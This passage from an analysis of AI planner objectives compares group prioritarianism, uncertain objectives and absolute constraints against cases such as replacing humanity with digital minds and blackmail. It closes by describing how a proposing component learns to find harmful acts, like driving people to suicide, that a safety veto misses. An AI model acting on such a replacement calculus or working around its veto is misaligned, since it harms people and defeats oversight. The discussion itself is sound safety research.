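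Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise between people and happy digital minds that gives 99.99% of resources to the minds and 0.01% to people. A total utilitarian would consider this about 99.99% as good as giving the minds everything. Because digital minds could make the world so much richer, people might find the compromise more than 90% as desirable as keeping everything themselves. They add that any compromise should include measures against the efficient production of misery. Such measures would also protect a leximin planner from blackmail.

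### Group prioritarianism

Group prioritarianism is an attempt to justify a similar compromise by applying the concave function to each group's total well-being instead of each individual's. If people have total well-being $W_h$ and digital minds have $W_d$, the score is $g(W_h) + g(W_d)$. As humanity's total falls towards zero, each further unit lost lowers the score by more, so at some point replacing more people with digital minds no longer raises the score.

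How much people keep depends heavily on $g$. The table shows how a planner would divide a fixed supply of resources if digital minds got 1,000 times as much well-being from each unit as people do.

| Priority between groups | Humanity's share | Digital minds' share |
|---|---|---|
| Square root (γ = 0.5) | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Logarithm (γ = 1) | 50% | 50% |
| Atkinson, γ = 2 | 96.9% | 3.1% |
| Leximin | 99.9% | 0.1% |

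If digital minds were 10,000 times as efficient, the square-root rule would give people 0.01%, the same share as in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise.

Under this view, the planner also keeps the person at 2 if well-being is summed within each group, because removing that person would lower humanity's total from 19 to 17. But a plain sum gives no priority to the worse off within a group, so the planner would take one unit from the person at 2 if that gave the person at 9 two more. Using a prioritarian sum within each group would restore that priority, but it would also bring back the problems with variable populations.

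The definition of a group matters even more. If each person is a separate group, the view is ordinary prioritarianism, and if everyone belongs to one group, the priority for worse-off groups has no effect. Suppose each group's score is the square root of its total welfare. One group with a total of 100 scores 10, while two groups with totals of 50 have a combined score of about 14.1. A planner could therefore raise its score by dividing people into separate groups, even if nobody's life improved.

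Refusing to compare worlds that contain different groups blocks that trick. The planner then has no reason to create a new group, but also no reason to avoid creating a miserable one. Whether blackmail works also depends on an arbitrary choice about how to group minds. If the mind at −100 belongs to a huge, happy group of digital minds, its suffering hardly changes the group's total, but if it counts as a group of its own, its owner has almost as much power as before.

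### Uncertain objectives

Eckersley responds to the impossibility theorems by arguing that AI systems should not have a single complete ranking of outcomes when the stakes are high. A system could leave some pairs of outcomes unranked, or assign probabilities to different rankings.

There is a limit to how well either option can respect our intuitions. Suppose we have strong intuitions that A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A. If the system leaves only the last pair unranked, the other two judgments still imply that A is better than C, so it has to leave at least two pairs unranked. If it instead assigns probabilities to complete rankings, each ranking violates at least one of the three intuitions. The probabilities of violating them therefore add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be a third or more. For a cycle of $n$ steps, Eckersley proves that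 the highest probability of violation is at least $1/n$.

Uncertainty about which rule is correct can prevent an action only if the candidate rules disagree about it, and even then the planner may go ahead. Suppose a planner gives each of the five rules in the table a probability of 20%. Under four of them, removing the person at 2 is an improvement, so the planner is 80% confident that it should be done. If the planner acts only when all five rules agree, that person is safe. But replacing people with digital minds is an improvement under all five, so the planner would still do that.

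Eckersley says an uncertain system could do nothing, ask people, choose at random or search for a clearly better option, among other things, but that none of these is ideal. Random choice would be risky in the blackmail case. A planner that gave leximin a 5% probability and followed it 5% of the time would have a 64% chance of giving in to at least one of 20 demands. Ignoring rules below a minimum probability would prevent this. Searching for a better option is more promising, because a capable planner may find a way to help the person at 2 that is acceptable under every rule. But a wider search could also find more outcomes like the replacement of humanity, which look good only because all the rules share a mistake.

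Eckersley also conjectures that uncertain agents will let others keep their power unless those others threaten a wide range of objectives. The conjecture would not apply to a planner that was certain about replacing humanity, even if it were uncertain about other things.

### Absolute constraints

*Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) proposes forbidding certain acts however much value they would produce, and one of its main examples is replacing humanity with more efficient beings. Barrington argues that if an AI system plans to kill millions of people, its goals are much more likely to be flawed than the killing is to be justified. This argument applies well to a planner whose formula recommends removing the person at welfare level 2.

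A designer might instead try to make the system believe that people are more valuable than any number of digital minds. Barrington warns that a capable system could find evidence against this belief or draw strange conclusions from it. It might decide that human DNA is what matters and fill the world with creatures that have human DNA but no feelings. A constraint requires no false belief. Like Rawls's restriction to institutions, it limits the options to which leximin or a prioritarian sum is applied without changing how either ranks them.

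One of Barrington's designs has a part that proposes acts and another that vetoes any with an unacceptable risk of violating a duty. The system compares acts by their expected violations of duty and uses expected value only to break ties. Without some adjustment, this ranking would have the same flaw as leximin, because any reduction in the risk of killing someone, however small, would outweigh every other benefit.

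Barrington therefore rounds the expected violations before comparing them. If the system rounds to the nearest hundredth of a death, it treats an act with 0.004 expected deaths as having none. A hundred such acts add up to 0.4 expected deaths, so the system also has to keep track of the risks it has already taken. If a planner serves ten billion people, a policy that gives each person a one-in-a-billion risk of death has ten expected deaths. The designer has to choose a coarser unit for such policies or accept that the planner can do very little. Barrington lets the unit depend on context.

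A ban on killing would save the person at 2 and prevent the planner from killing people to make room for digital minds. It would not stop the planner from discouraging births until humanity died out, or from creating 101 billion people at level 1. Each of these would need its own constraint. The ban also would not prevent blackmail, unless handing over the electricity counted as killing. If the ban covered digital minds too, it would forbid the planner to end the tortured mind's life, even if that were the only way to stop its suffering.

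Barrington acknowledges that constraints can have loopholes, such as making people so miserable that they kill themselves. The part of the system that proposes acts learns what the veto will block, and a more capable version would be better at finding harmful acts that the veto does not detect.
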